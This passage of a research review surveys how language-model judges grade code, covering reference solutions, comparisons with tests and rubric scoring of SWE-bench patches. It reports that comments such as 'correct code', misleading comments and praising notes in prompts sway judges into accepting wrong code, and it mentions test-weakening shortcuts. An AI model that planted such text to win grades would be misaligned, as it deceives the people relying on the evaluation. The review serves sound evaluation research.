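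*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges on open-ended answers in three languages. Without a reference, the judges often accepted incorrect answers. Adding a reference changed up to 85% of their verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with a sample of human judgments.

The likely reason is that a judge without a reference has to solve the problem itself. *No Free Labels* (2025) compared judges with financial experts on 1,200 answers, many of them to difficult finance questions. Without a reference, the judges agreed well with the experts only on questions they could answer themselves. Giving the judges references written by experts largely fixed this. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) found that without the answer key, two small judges couldn't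 tell right answers about solar cells from wrong ones.

A reference solution shows only one of many correct programs, so a judge may reward resemblance to it and refuse credit for a valid alternative. Results outside programming suggest that this risk depends on how many good answers exist. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked judges to find errors in news summaries. Showing a judge the original article made its complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. On questions with a single answer, a reference helped. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports the same pattern for a small judge. With a reference, the judge came close to Claude Opus on a benchmark of questions that mostly have one right answer, except on code. On precise instructions that many different responses could satisfy, the judge was right 28%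 of the time with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

Code falls between these cases because the task usually fixes the result for each input but not how to compute it. Tong and Zhang provide the most direct comparison for code, though the models they used are now old. The table shows Kendall correlations between CodeJudge's scores and the ground truth, without and with the reference.

| Data | Ground truth | GPT-3.5, without → with | Llama-3-70B, without → with |
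|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X | Tests | 0.502 → 0.612 | 0.619 → 0.681 |
| APPS | Tests | 0.153 → 0.354 | 0.359 → 0.391 |
| BigCodeBench | Tests | 0.317 → 0.392 | 0.298 → 0.440 |
| CoNaLa | Developers' ratings | 0.538 → 0.457 | 0.628 → 0.572 |

The reference solution helped the judge wherever tests determined whether code was correct. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 80.6% on HumanEval-X, from 57.0% to 68.3% on APPS, and from 54.6% to 74.6% on BigCodeBench. The gain for Llama on APPS is uncertain because Tong and Zhang report its correlation without a reference as 0.359 in one place and 0.153 in another. The lower figure is probably a copying error, since it is identical to GPT-3.5's.

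On CoNaLa, including the reference worsened the results for all four judge models. The decline was larger for ICE-Score than for CodeJudge. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, ICE-Score's correlation fell from 0.462 to 0.253. Tong and Zhang suggest that the judge gave too much weight to differences from the reference. That is plausible, but CoNaLa also differs from the other datasets in ways that could explain the result. Its snippets are short enough to judge without a reference. Developers rated them for usefulness, and a wrong snippet can still be useful if it is easy to fix. CodeJudge also used its list of errors on CoNaLa and its yes-or-no verdict on the other datasets.

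SE-Jury includes direct rating both with and without the reference solution, but Zhou and colleagues report scores only for combinations of strategies, so the results don't isolate how the reference affects direct rating.

The evidence favours showing the judge the reference solution when it grades steps, especially on tasks it might not be able to solve itself. The judge may still reward code for resembling the reference, so it needs instructions on what to compare.

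### When the reference sorts and the candidate uses a heap

Suppose one step of a task is to return the k highest scores, highest first. The reference sorts the whole list and takes the first k scores:

```python
def top_k(scores, k):
    return sorted(scores, reverse=True)[:k]
```

The candidate uses a heap, a data structure that gives quick access to its smallest element. It adds the scores one at a time and removes the smallest whenever the heap holds more than k:

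```python
import heapq

def top_k(scores, k):
    heap = []
    for s in scores:
        heapq.heappush(heap, s)
        if len(heap) > k:
            heapq.heappop(heap)
    return sorted(heap, reverse=True)
```

For the scores 70, 95, 88 and 60 and k = 2, both functions return [95, 88], so both complete the step, although they have little text in common. A judge that lists the reference's properties might write "sorts all the scores" and mark the heap version down, but the heap version passes if the judge instead writes "returns the k highest scores in descending order".

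If the last line were just `return heap`, the function would return [88, 95], which has the right scores in the wrong order. A judge that recognizes a standard heap method and doesn't trace the last line would wrongly give the code credit. The judge therefore has to accept code that differs greatly from the reference solution while still catching small errors like this one.

The judge also shouldn't require the code to match the reference on inputs the task rules out. For k = −1, the reference returns every score except the lowest, because of how Python handles negative indices, while the heap version returns an empty list. If k is always at least 1 in the task, this difference shouldn't affect the mark.

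The following instruction covers these cases:

The judge should treat the reference as one correct solution and grade each step by what the candidate's code does. The code's results must match the reference's for every input the task allows, including order and format, and the code must use any method the task requires. It may differ in its algorithm, names, library calls and division into functions, and it may include extra checks that don't change a required result. If the task leaves a case open, the judge should instead accept any sensible result that doesn't stop the program. The judge should trace the code on a normal input and on each special case the reference handles. Before rejecting a complete function, it should write down an allowed input, the candidate's result and the required result.

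The last rule makes it harder to reject code just for looking different, and it gives a script a test case to run. For the faulty heap version, the judge would write down the four scores, k = 2, and the two outputs, [88, 95] and [95, 88]. But a judge that overlooks a bug has no grounds to reject the function, so the rule saves some correct code from rejection but also lets more faulty code pass. Tracing the special cases first is meant to help the judge catch such bugs.

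Researchers can test such an instruction with programs whose correct marks they already know. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, has its judges grade three controls for each case: the reference solution itself, the reference for a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. For code, the judge should mark every step done for the reference and none for an unrelated program or a copy of the task description. These controls wouldn't expose a judge that rewards resemblance to the reference, because the reference matches itself perfectly. To detect that, researchers need a fourth control, a program like the heap version that passes the tests but looks nothing like the reference.

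## Systematic errors of judge models when they read code

Some judge errors recur because a particular feature of the code or the prompt shifts the marks in the same direction each time. The table groups the errors researchers have measured by whether they raise or lower marks. A judge's preference for code that resembles the reference can add to either kind.

| What the judge does | Direction | Typical effect on a step |
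|---|---|---|
| Invents a flaw or an extra requirement | Missed credit | Done becomes partial |
| Follows a comment that misdescribes the code | Missed credit | Done becomes partial |
| Returns no usable answer | Missed credit | Any mark can become missing |
| Accepts a plausible claim without checking it | False credit | Partial becomes done |
| Follows a comment that calls the code correct | False credit | Partial becomes done |
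| Overlooks a small alteration | False credit | Partial becomes done |
| Prefers whatever the prompt praises | Either | Depends on what the prompt praises |

### Correct code that judges reject

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models over 1,400 short Python programs, half correct and half with a bug. The programs came from HumanEval, MBPP (a set of short exercises) and QuixBugs (algorithms with known defects). The models saw the task description and the code, but no tests or reference solution. One prompt asked only for a yes or no on whether the code met the requirement. Another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program after every "no". The table gives the HumanEval results for the shortest and longest prompts.

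| Judge | Correct code rejected, short → long prompt | Buggy code accepted, short → long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% → 73.2% | 2.4% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% → 36.0% | 2.4% → 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% → 34.1% | 8.5% → 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% → 48.8% | 6.7% → 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% → 84.1% | 17.1% → 6.1% |

Every judge rejected more correct code with the longer prompt. On MBPP, GPT-4o rejected 184 correct programs with the short prompt and 451 with the long one. Some of these rejections may be reasonable, because a short task description can allow several behaviours and the benchmark's solution implements only one.

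These results seem to conflict with Tong and Zhang's finding that judges do better when they write an analysis first. But Jin and Chen's prompts ask for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation can't inform the verdict. Apparently, just asking for an explanation and a fix makes a "no" more likely.

Jin and Chen classified the reasons for 4,190 wrongful rejections. In 48% of them, the judge reported a wrong algorithm or a missing step, often without naming an input that would fail. In 14% it added a requirement, in 13% it reported a nonexistent boundary error, and in 12% it misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. On the student report, a judge that adds requirements might mark the letter-grade function as partial for accepting averages above 100, which the task never mentions.

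The tested remedy uses the judge's correction as evidence. When the judge rejects a program and supplies a fix, a script runs both the original and the fixed program on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passes and the fix either behaves the same or fails, the script reverses the rejection. If only the fix passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the script falls back on the benchmark's tests and has the judge try again, up to twice.

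With this filter, the five models' average rejection rate for correct programs fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. The acceptance rate for buggy programs rose by at most 2.5 percentage points for any model. However, a researcher who has the benchmark's tests could score the programs without a judge. In step-by-step grading, a script could instead run the candidate's function and the matching reference function on the same inputs, but Jin and Chen did not test that version.

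### Wrong feedback that judges accept

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study from the National University of Singapore, found the opposite tendency. In the study, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Each comment addressed a line of code and told the student what to change. Each model then judged the comments from all 14. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% of those comments invalid because they gave wrong advice or referred to code that didn't exist.

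Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but caught under 25% of the invalid ones. Overall accuracy hides this weakness. A judge with exactly those rates would be right about 91% of the time, but its kappa would be only 0.24, and a judge that accepted every comment would be right slightly more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments (53.5%) but also accepted the fewest valid ones (83.8%). About a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 judges.

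Jain and colleagues tested several ways to combine the judges. They measured how far each method's estimate of a model's share of valid comments was from the experts' figure, and report the largest error:

| Method | Largest error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority of the 14 judges | 14.8 |
| Majority, after repairing unreadable answers | 4.8 |
| Reject if at least 4 of the 14 object, after repair | 2.8 |
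| Statistical correction based on five labelled sets | 1.2 |

The repairs mattered because 9.7% of the judges' answers were unusable. Often the judge hadn't reproduced the comment or its line number accurately enough for a script to match them.

The four-vote veto improved the estimated share of valid comments much more than it improved the judgments of individual comments. It caught 30.9% of invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote, and accepted 95.5% of valid ones. The estimate is accurate mainly because about 92% of comments are valid, and at that share the valid comments it rejects nearly offset the invalid ones it accepts. If only 60% were valid, the same error rates would give an estimate of 85%.

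The statistical correction uses the same formula as the Rogan–Gladen correction, so it doesn't change any individual mark either. It also needs expert labels, and labelling five of the six sets took about 200 hours.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ in what the judge marks, how the prompt presents it, and how many items are correct.

| | Jin and Chen | Jain and colleagues |
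|---|---|---|
| Item | A program | A comment on a program that contains a mistake |
| Correct items | 50% | About 92% |
| Wrong items | Programs with planted or known bugs | Mistakes that language models made when writing feedback |
| Role in the prompt | A senior engineer who reviews code | A checker of a teaching assistant's feedback |
| Reason to reject | The program has a fault | The comment is wrong about the fault or the fix |

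The most important difference is probably whether the judge marks code or comments on code. A judge that finds fault with code too readily will reject correct programs, and it may also accept an invalid comment because the comment alleges a fault. The same tendency could therefore produce both results, although neither study tested this.

The prompts also encourage different answers. With Jin and Chen's longest prompt, the judge is to propose a fix only after answering "no", but the request for a fix suggests that there is something to fix. Jain and colleagues' prompt attributes the feedback to a teaching assistant and includes an example of a valid comment, though it also includes a warning that comments may be invalid.

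The share of correct items doesn't directly change either error rate, because researchers compute the rates separately for correct and incorrect items, but it may have an indirect effect. The judges in Singapore received all the comments on a program together, and most were valid, which could have made the judges more likely to accept the invalid ones. The few invalid comments also came from a capable model, so they were probably plausible.

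Step-by-step grading resembles Jin and Chen's experiment in that the judge reads code, and it resembles the other study in that a strong candidate's steps are mostly correct and its errors were made by a language model. Suppose the true coverage is 0.8. With GPT-4o's error rates from the short HumanEval prompt, the observed score would be about 0.60. With a judge that accepts 96% of correct steps and catches 25% of wrong ones, it would be about 0.92. Averaging the two sets of rates would describe neither judge, so researchers need to measure the rates on steps from their own tasks.

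### Names, comments and claims of authority

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether features that don't affect what a program does can change the verdict. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they took 200 beginner-level contest problems, with one correct and one incorrect human-written program per problem. They removed all comments and had six models judge the 2,000 programs without a reference solution. They then made six kinds of superficial change, one at a time, and had the models judge the programs again. These are GPT-4o's results on Python:

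| Change to the program | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 36.9% |
| A comment that says "correct code" | 7.8% | 49.0% |
| A comment that implies an expert wrote it | 15.4% | 39.2% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 12.7% | 44.6% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 39.5% | 17.5% |
| A comment that implies a beginner wrote it | 20.4% | 29.0% |
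| An extra function that the program never uses | 22.3% | 32.8% |

Adding the comment "correct code" led GPT-4o to accept another 12 of every 100 wrong programs. Llama 3.1 70B's acceptance of wrong Python programs rose even more, from 16.5% to 41.9%. Misleading comments had the strongest effect in making judges reject correct programs. In step-by-step grading, an outdated comment such as "returns the median" above a correct averaging function could likewise lead a judge to mark the step partial instead of done.

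Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across models and languages, but adding more made the judge more lenient. With eight unused functions, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 53.4% of wrong Python programs, up from 36.5%. Long variable names had a similar effect, even though random names make code harder for people to read.

The average change in accuracy differed little between programming languages, ranging from 7.4 percentage points for C++ to 8.0 for Python. Larger models weren't reliably more robust. Misleading comments changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points on average, compared with 16.1 for the smaller GPT-4o mini. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) also found that all 26 judge models it tested were sensitive to variable names and misleading comments.

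Moon and colleagues had the judge write test cases before giving its verdict. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python, this reduced the average effect of the superficial changes from 8.4 to 4.1 points on wrong programs, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. It also made the judge stricter. On the unchanged programs, the judge rejected 36.2% of the correct ones, up from 20.3%, and accepted 30.3% of the wrong ones, down from 36.5%, so its overall accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

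A simpler precaution is to have a script delete comments and unused functions before the judge reads the code. Moon and colleagues did not test this as a remedy, but deleted comments can't influence the judge. This is harder with the Group Think candidates, which mix code with plans and remarks about progress. If a thread writes that it has finished the averaging function, that sentence might influence the judge in the same way as the "correct code" comment. A script would have to extract the code, send only that to the judge, then match the marks to positions in the original text.

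### Praise in the prompt

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) changed the judge's prompt but not the code. They used 5,352 pairs from *CodeJudgeBench*, each containing one right and one wrong answer to a code-generation, code-repair or unit-test-writing task. The judge had to choose between answer A and answer B. Most of the altered prompts included a short note describing the two answers, for example calling A's tone confident and B's hesitant. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model specialized in code, chose the right answer on the code-generation pairs.

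| Note in the prompt | When A was right | When B was right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| A is confident, B hesitant | 92.6% | 8.4% |
| A is a refined revision, B the original draft | 86.9% | 16.8% |
| A follows an expert handbook, B doesn't | 78.1% | 23.9% |
| A is long and detailed, B concise | 30.4% | 72.1% |

With the note about tone, the judge chose A almost regardless of the code. If Zhao and colleagues had always put the right answer first, the note would have seemed to make the judge much more accurate. Their results for a GPT model therefore call for caution, because they tested it only with the right answer as A. Its accuracy on code generation rose from 80.0% to 89.2% with a note that A was a refined revision, but this could just reflect a stronger preference for A. With a note that a well-known model had written A, accuracy on unit tests fell from 77.5% to 62.5%.

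Running the judge twice doesn't reveal the problem. Adding the note about tone raised the share of code-generation pairs on which Qwen2.5-Coder gave the same answer in both runs from 58.6% to 86.1%, because the model followed the note consistently.

Another small model, Qwen3-4B, gave a usable verdict in only 44% of cases. It often kept writing until it ran out of space. Zhao and colleagues excluded the cases without a usable verdict from the accuracy figures. In the Group Think format, a step without a token counts as missing, so a judge that stopped following the format could deny credit for correct steps without any visible failure.

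Zhao and colleagues recommend judging each pair in both orders, using neutral prompts, repeating runs, and sending unstable cases to tests or human reviewers. They did not measure how much these precautions reduce the errors. Swapping the order has no direct equivalent when the judge marks a single candidate, but the prompt can still avoid naming the system that wrote the code or calling the code an improved version. Researchers can check whether such a label affects the grade by grading the same code under two different labels.

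### Small alterations

*Semantic vs Structural Signals* (2026) compared LLM judges' ratings of code quality with the code's log-probability, a measure of how likely a language model would be to write exactly that code for the task. Both methods scored code on HumanEval-X without a reference. The judges, especially the larger ones, did well on model-generated code but failed to distinguish correct solutions from minimally altered copies. Log-probability consistently separated the two but did worse on model-generated code.

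This weakness matters most when the judge has to tell a done step from a partial one. A missing step usually leaves a visible gap, but a partial step may differ from a done one by a single character or line, such as the empty-list check missing from the student report. If the judge overlooks such a detail, it marks the partial step done.

Judges sometimes catch small bugs. In Jin and Chen's experiment, GPT-4o with the short prompt accepted only 2.4% of the buggy HumanEval programs, though it also rejected a quarter of the correct ones. On QuixBugs, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 22.5% of the defective programs and Mistral Small accepted 40%. Accuracy probably depends on both the type of bug and the question the judge is asked. A judge that must answer yes or no may lean toward rejecting code, while one that rates quality may give a nearly correct program almost full marks.

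Log-probability would be hard to use as a remedy in step-by-step grading. The result concerns pairs of nearly identical programs, but a grader usually has only one version of the candidate, so a low log-probability might only reflect an unusual style. The models may also have seen the original HumanEval solutions during training, which would make the altered copies less probable for reasons unrelated to correctness.

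Programs with deliberately added bugs are useful for measuring the judge's error rate. A script can change one operator in one function of the reference solution, then run the function to confirm that its result is now wrong. The judge should mark every step as done except the one with the bug. Since the judge can see the reference, a one-character difference might be too easy to spot. Rewriting the function in another style before adding the bug would make the test more realistic.

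### From whole programs to single steps

None of these experiments had a judge mark the steps of a longer program against a reference solution. The HumanEval experiments used functions about as long as one step, but the judge saw each function by itself. Moon and colleagues used whole contest programs, and Zhao and colleagues used pairs of complete answers. Jain and colleagues had the judges mark several items per program, but the items were comments about code. So none of them tested whether a misleading comment in one function would affect only that step's mark or the marks for the whole program.

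A judge that marks each step can also blame the wrong step, an error that a verdict on the whole program can't show. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare judges' explanations with the known bugs in programs that the judges had correctly rejected. Depending on the judge and the benchmark, the explanations described the right symptom, such as a crash or a wrong output, in 91% to 100% of cases, but identified the right type of bug in only 38% to 75%.

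On the student report, a judge might correctly detect that the program crashes for Diana but attribute the crash to the function that combines the lines. It would then mark the combining step as partial and the averaging step as done. These two errors, one missed credit and one false credit, leave the coverage score unchanged at 0.6.

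## How step marks compare with running the code

The obvious way to check a judge is to run the same code and compare its marks with the results. Researchers have done this for single functions and for changes to existing software. But the studies below compare the judge with one pass-or-fail result for the whole function or change, so they are only indirect evidence about marks for individual steps.

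### Partial credit from tests alone

Running tests can also give partial credit, without an LLM judge. *CodeEval* (Brahman and Mahoor, 2026) scores each program by the share of its tests that it passes, so a program that passes 7 out of 10 gets 0.7. The benchmark's 602 hand-written Python problems have an average of only 2.4 tests each, which leaves few possible scores between 0 and 1.

The share of tests passed is still not the share of steps done, as one of their problems shows. The task is to write a generator, a function that produces values one at a time, for the running sum of a list. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 it should produce 1, 3, 6, 10, 15. The three tests use that list, an empty list, and a list with negative numbers. A generator that never produces anything passes only the empty-list test and scores 0.33. A generator that outputs each total just before adding the next number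 (0, 1, 3, 6, 10) also passes only that test and gets the same score, although swapping two lines would fix it.

Separate tests for each step come closer to measuring coverage. SciCode, a 2024 benchmark of programming problems from scientific research, divides 80 problems into 338 subproblems, each with its own function header and tests. The model can build on its own solutions to the earlier subproblems or on correct ones supplied by the researchers. The same choice matters for the student candidate:

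| Step | Tested with the candidate's own earlier functions | Tested with correct earlier functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Average | Fail | Fail |
| 2. Letter grade | Pass | Pass |
| 3. Format | Pass | Pass |
| 4. Combine | Fail | Pass |
| 5. Print | Fail | Fail |
| Score | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The last column matches a careful judge's marks if partial marks count as zero. Where such tests exist, they are probably a better choice than a judge, but they only work if every candidate uses the prescribed functions. For example, a candidate that averages, grades and formats in a single loop has no averaging function for a test to call. Group Think's threads don't use prescribed functions either.

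### Judges and tests on single functions

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, then compared the verdicts with test results in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. People wrote some of the functions, and the same eight models wrote the rest. The tasks came from CoderEval (unrelated to CodeEval), a benchmark whose functions often depend on other code in a software project.

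The judges saw a description of the function but no reference solution. Crupi and colleagues expected that a reference would help substantially, but they wanted to imitate code review, where there usually isn't one. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge overall:

| GPT-4-turbo's verdicts | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Correct functions accepted | 72% | 46% |
| Wrong functions accepted | 50% | 35% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.21 | 0.10 |

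Such a judge would be nearly useless for comparing systems. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (s + t − 1 in the Rogan–Gladen correction) is 0.22 for Java and 0.11 for Python. So if two systems' true shares of correct Java functions differed by 20 percentage points, the shares the judge marked correct would differ by only about 4 points.

The error rates also depended on who wrote the code. All the human-written functions in the study passed their tests, yet GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the Java ones, compared with 28% of all correct Java functions. Crupi and colleagues suggest that this is because human code looks less natural to a language model. A judge's error rates on human-written code may not apply to model-written code.

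In a sample of the eight judges' errors examined by hand, the most common reason for accepting a wrong function was a missed bug (37%). In 32% of wrong acceptances the judge didn't know about other code that the function needed, and in 27% the task description was ambiguous. A reference solution could help with both. In a third of the cases where judges rejected correct functions, they reported faults or omissions that weren't there.

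In another test, Crupi and colleagues took 332 functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5 had both correctly accepted and made two altered copies of each. One copy had a random bug, and the other had a harmless change, such as a renamed variable or a "for" loop rewritten as a "while" loop. GPT-4-turbo rejected at least 88% of the buggy copies, but also 21% of the harmless Java copies and 36% of the harmless Python ones.

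The judge rejected planted bugs far more often than it rejected wrong Java functions in the main experiment, where the rate was 50%. Some of the gap may be because the judge had already assessed the original functions correctly, so they were probably easier to read. But models' own mistakes also tend to look more plausible than a random change to an operator, which can look odd. A researcher who measures a judge's error rate with planted bugs should therefore expect the judge to miss more of the real ones.

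GPT-4-turbo is several generations old. *CodeJudgeBench*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, tested newer judges on harder code. Its problems come mainly from programming contests, strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the pairs of right and wrong answers, and tests determined which was right. Guessing which answer is right would succeed half the time. These accuracies are from the preprint of *CodeJudgeBench*:

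| Judge | Writing code | Repairing code | Writing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% |

The first three models reason at length before they answer, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not. Even the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B (71.2% on writing code) did better than every non-reasoning judge. That is further evidence against the Group Think format, which allows no reasoning. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges probably do better.

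Choosing between two programs is easier for an LLM judge than grading one. When ten open-weight judges rated programs one at a time on a scale of 1 to 5, they gave the correct and the wrong program the same rating in 37% to 60% of pairs. QwQ-32B rated the correct program higher in 46% of pairs, the wrong one higher in 7%, and both the same in 47%. Counting each tie as half a right answer gives it an accuracy of 69%, compared with 77% when it saw both programs together. Step-by-step grading also looks at one program at a time, and a coverage score for five steps has only six possible values if steps marked partial earn nothing. A correct program and a near miss are therefore likely to tie unless the judge finds the exact fault.

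As in Crupi and colleagues' study, accuracy depended on the source of the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 90% of the pairs that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote, but in only 73% of the pairs it wrote itself. Both programs in a pair come from the same model, so favouritism need not explain the gap. Problem difficulty could, because a pair requires a problem that the model solves only some of the time, and for a stronger coding model those problems are harder. A judge may therefore be least accurate on the best systems.

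Deleting comments from the code keeps them from misleading the judge, but in *CodeJudgeBench* it lowered the average accuracy of 12 judges from 70.3% to 69.3%. Ordinary comments apparently help a little, so removing them makes sense mainly if misleading ones are a real risk.

### Choosing between changes to real software

Professional programmers mostly change existing software, where one edit can affect many files. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified tests this kind of work with 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and an issue (a bug report or feature request), then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The patch resolves the task if the changed code passes every hidden test, including tests of the fix and tests that existing features still work.

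*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for picking good patches without running them. First, an agent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) explores the project and writes criteria weighted from 1 to 3. The criteria cover which files the patch should change, whether it does what the issue requires, whether it avoids shortcuts such as weakening tests, and how the changed code should behave. Then a judge (GPT-5) reads each patch and marks each criterion as met or unmet. The score is the weighted share of criteria met.

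Two small models wrote 16 patches for each task. The table gives the share of tasks that the highest-scoring patch resolved.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| By tests that the agent wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| By similarity to a patch that the agent wrote | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| By a judge's direct rating | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| By the criteria | 40.6% | 54.2% |
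| By the hidden tests (the upper limit) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The criteria closed more than half the gap between random choice and the upper limit. They also beat tests written by the same agent, so running code is not always more reliable than reading it. An agent's tests have to run in the project's environment, and they help only if good patches pass and bad ones fail. Comparing patches with a model-written solution also did worse than the criteria, although the judge there rated overall similarity rather than checking what each part accomplished.

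Some patches passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7. In a sample of 100 tasks, GPT-5 classified 54% of these patches' unmet criteria as useful complaints, such as an unhandled edge case, and 46% as redundant, too specific or otherwise mistaken. This is a weak check because GPT-5 had also marked the criteria.

### Measuring patches with repository-grounded rubrics

In November 2026, Gerek and colleagues adapted this method to measure how fully a patch meets a task's requirements. They work at Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics, and propose using the scores to compare coding agents on a company's own software. This gives them a commercial interest in the result, but they published their criteria, the judge's marks and a script that recomputes the main figures.

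The criteria come from the issue and the project's code, not from a reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explores the project as it was before the fix, without access to later versions. It gets a target number of criteria based on how many lines the reference patch changed, but no other information about that patch. It is instructed to write criteria that any correct solution could meet, so it should not require a particular function name or location unless the issue does. The median list has 10 criteria.

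GPT-5.4 then reads the issue and the patch and marks each criterion as met or unmet. It has no access to the rest of the project or the criteria's weights. Writing the criteria for one task cost about $0.25, and judging a patch cost about half a cent.

Gerek and colleagues scored 7,291 patches that 15 systems had submitted to the benchmark's public leaderboard, where each patch already had a test result.

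| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean score of resolved patches | 0.836 |
| Mean score of unresolved patches | 0.513 |
| Mean score of reference patches | 0.814 |
| Mean per-task AUROC (400 tasks) | 0.826 |
| The same, on tasks not used to tune the instructions | 0.838 |

The per-task AUROC compares only patches for the same task, so it could be computed only for the 400 tasks that had both resolved and unresolved patches. On 109 of them, every resolved patch scored above every unresolved one, and on 35 the scores did no better than chance.

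The scores of resolved and unresolved patches still overlapped a lot. About 18% of unresolved patches scored at least as high as the average resolved patch, and about 8% of resolved patches scored no higher than the average unresolved one, so no fixed threshold would separate the two groups well.

The reference patches are the fixes that the projects' own developers accepted, and all of them pass the tests. Yet only 12% met every criterion, and 9% scored below 0.5. A low score could mean that the judge made an error, that a criterion is unnecessary or that the developers' fix is imperfect, and the average doesn't show which explanation is most common.

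Neither model was shown the reference, but resolved patches still scored higher when their code was similar to it, averaging 0.87 compared with 0.78 for those written differently. The per-task AUROC was also higher for the similar patches, at 0.872 compared with 0.763. Some criteria probably described the developers' approach as if it were the only one. The model may have inferred that approach from the existing code or remembered it from training, since all the tasks were already public by then.

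### New criteria change the score more than a new judgment

Gerek and colleagues repeated each stage of the process on 100 tasks:

| | Same criteria, judged again | New criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Typical variation in a patch's score (standard deviation) | 0.020 | 0.081 |
| Kendall rank correlation for four patches on one task | 0.96 | 0.73 to 0.75 |

Writing new criteria changed the scores about four times as much as judging again with the same criteria. A patch's scores under two different sets of criteria differed by 0.11 on average. The average AUROC ranged only from 0.818 to 0.842 across sets, so the method as a whole is more stable than any single score. A researcher who repeats only the judging will see very little variation and may trust the score too much.

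Even with fixed criteria, the judge occasionally made large errors. One Django task requires changing one line, which sets the default permissions for uploaded files. Four systems submitted only that change. Three of the patches scored 0.76, but the fourth scored 0.24 because the judge marked four criteria as unmet for that patch alone.

### Ranking systems by their failures

A graded score is most useful if it distinguishes one failure from another. Gerek and colleagues ranked the 15 systems by the average score of their failing patches alone. This ranking almost matched the ranking by share of tasks resolved, with a Spearman correlation of 0.968. The correlation was still 0.914 on the 42 tasks that every system failed, so the result isn't only due to systems failing different tasks.

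One explanation is that stronger systems come closer to a solution even when they fail. The individual test results partly support this. Failing patches that passed some of the tests for the fix had an average step mark of 0.72, while those that passed none averaged 0.47. Stronger systems also had more failing patches that passed some of these tests.

However, 2,999 of the 3,606 failing patches (83%) passed none of the tests for the fix, so the share of those tests passed can't measure partial progress in most failures. The scores for these 2,999 patches alone ranked the systems just as well, again with a correlation of 0.968, but the tests can't confirm that the higher-scoring patches were closer to working. Stronger systems may write broken code that looks more convincing, which a judge that only reads code would also rate more highly.

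A high score is very weak evidence that a patch from the strongest system works, because that system's failing patches scored on average only 0.06 below its successful ones. The average gap for the weakest system was 0.48.

Gerek and colleagues note that a pass or fail can show whether higher scores go with working patches, but not whether a patch scoring 0.7 is closer to completion than one scoring 0.6. They say they have not established that the score measures how many requirements a patch satisfies, or that the results hold beyond Python, this benchmark, and their one combination of models. They did not assess whether patches build and run. Their evidence that the criteria are complete and the marks correct comes only from individual cases, and they can't rule out that the models remembered reference solutions. As a next step, they suggest having people rank failing patches by how close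 each is to a finished solution.

### Two failed patches with high scores

Two of Gerek and colleagues' cases show why a high score on a failing patch is hard to interpret.

In the task django-16667, a date field in the web framework Django crashes if the year is too large. Thirteen of the 15 systems extended the existing error handling so that the field returns the same kind of fallback text as for other invalid dates. For the year 9223372036854775808, one patch returns "9223372036854775808-12-1". The developers' fix returns "0-0-0", and the hidden tests require exactly that text, although that text doesn't appear in the issue. All 15 patches fail the tests, but nine meet every criterion.

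In astropy-8707, two functions in an astronomy library should accept raw bytes as well as text. One patch makes this change to both functions but also leaves a stray fragment of code in another file. The fragment prevents Python from importing that file, so the test run stops with an error. The patch still scores 0.943 because the criteria concern the two functions and none checks that the changed files are valid Python.

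| | django-16667 | astropy-8707 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Fail | Fail |
| Score | 1.0 | 0.943 |
| Reason for the failure | The test requires text that the issue doesn't mention | A stray line prevents the import |
| Does the patch fix the reported problem? | Yes | Not until someone deletes the line |

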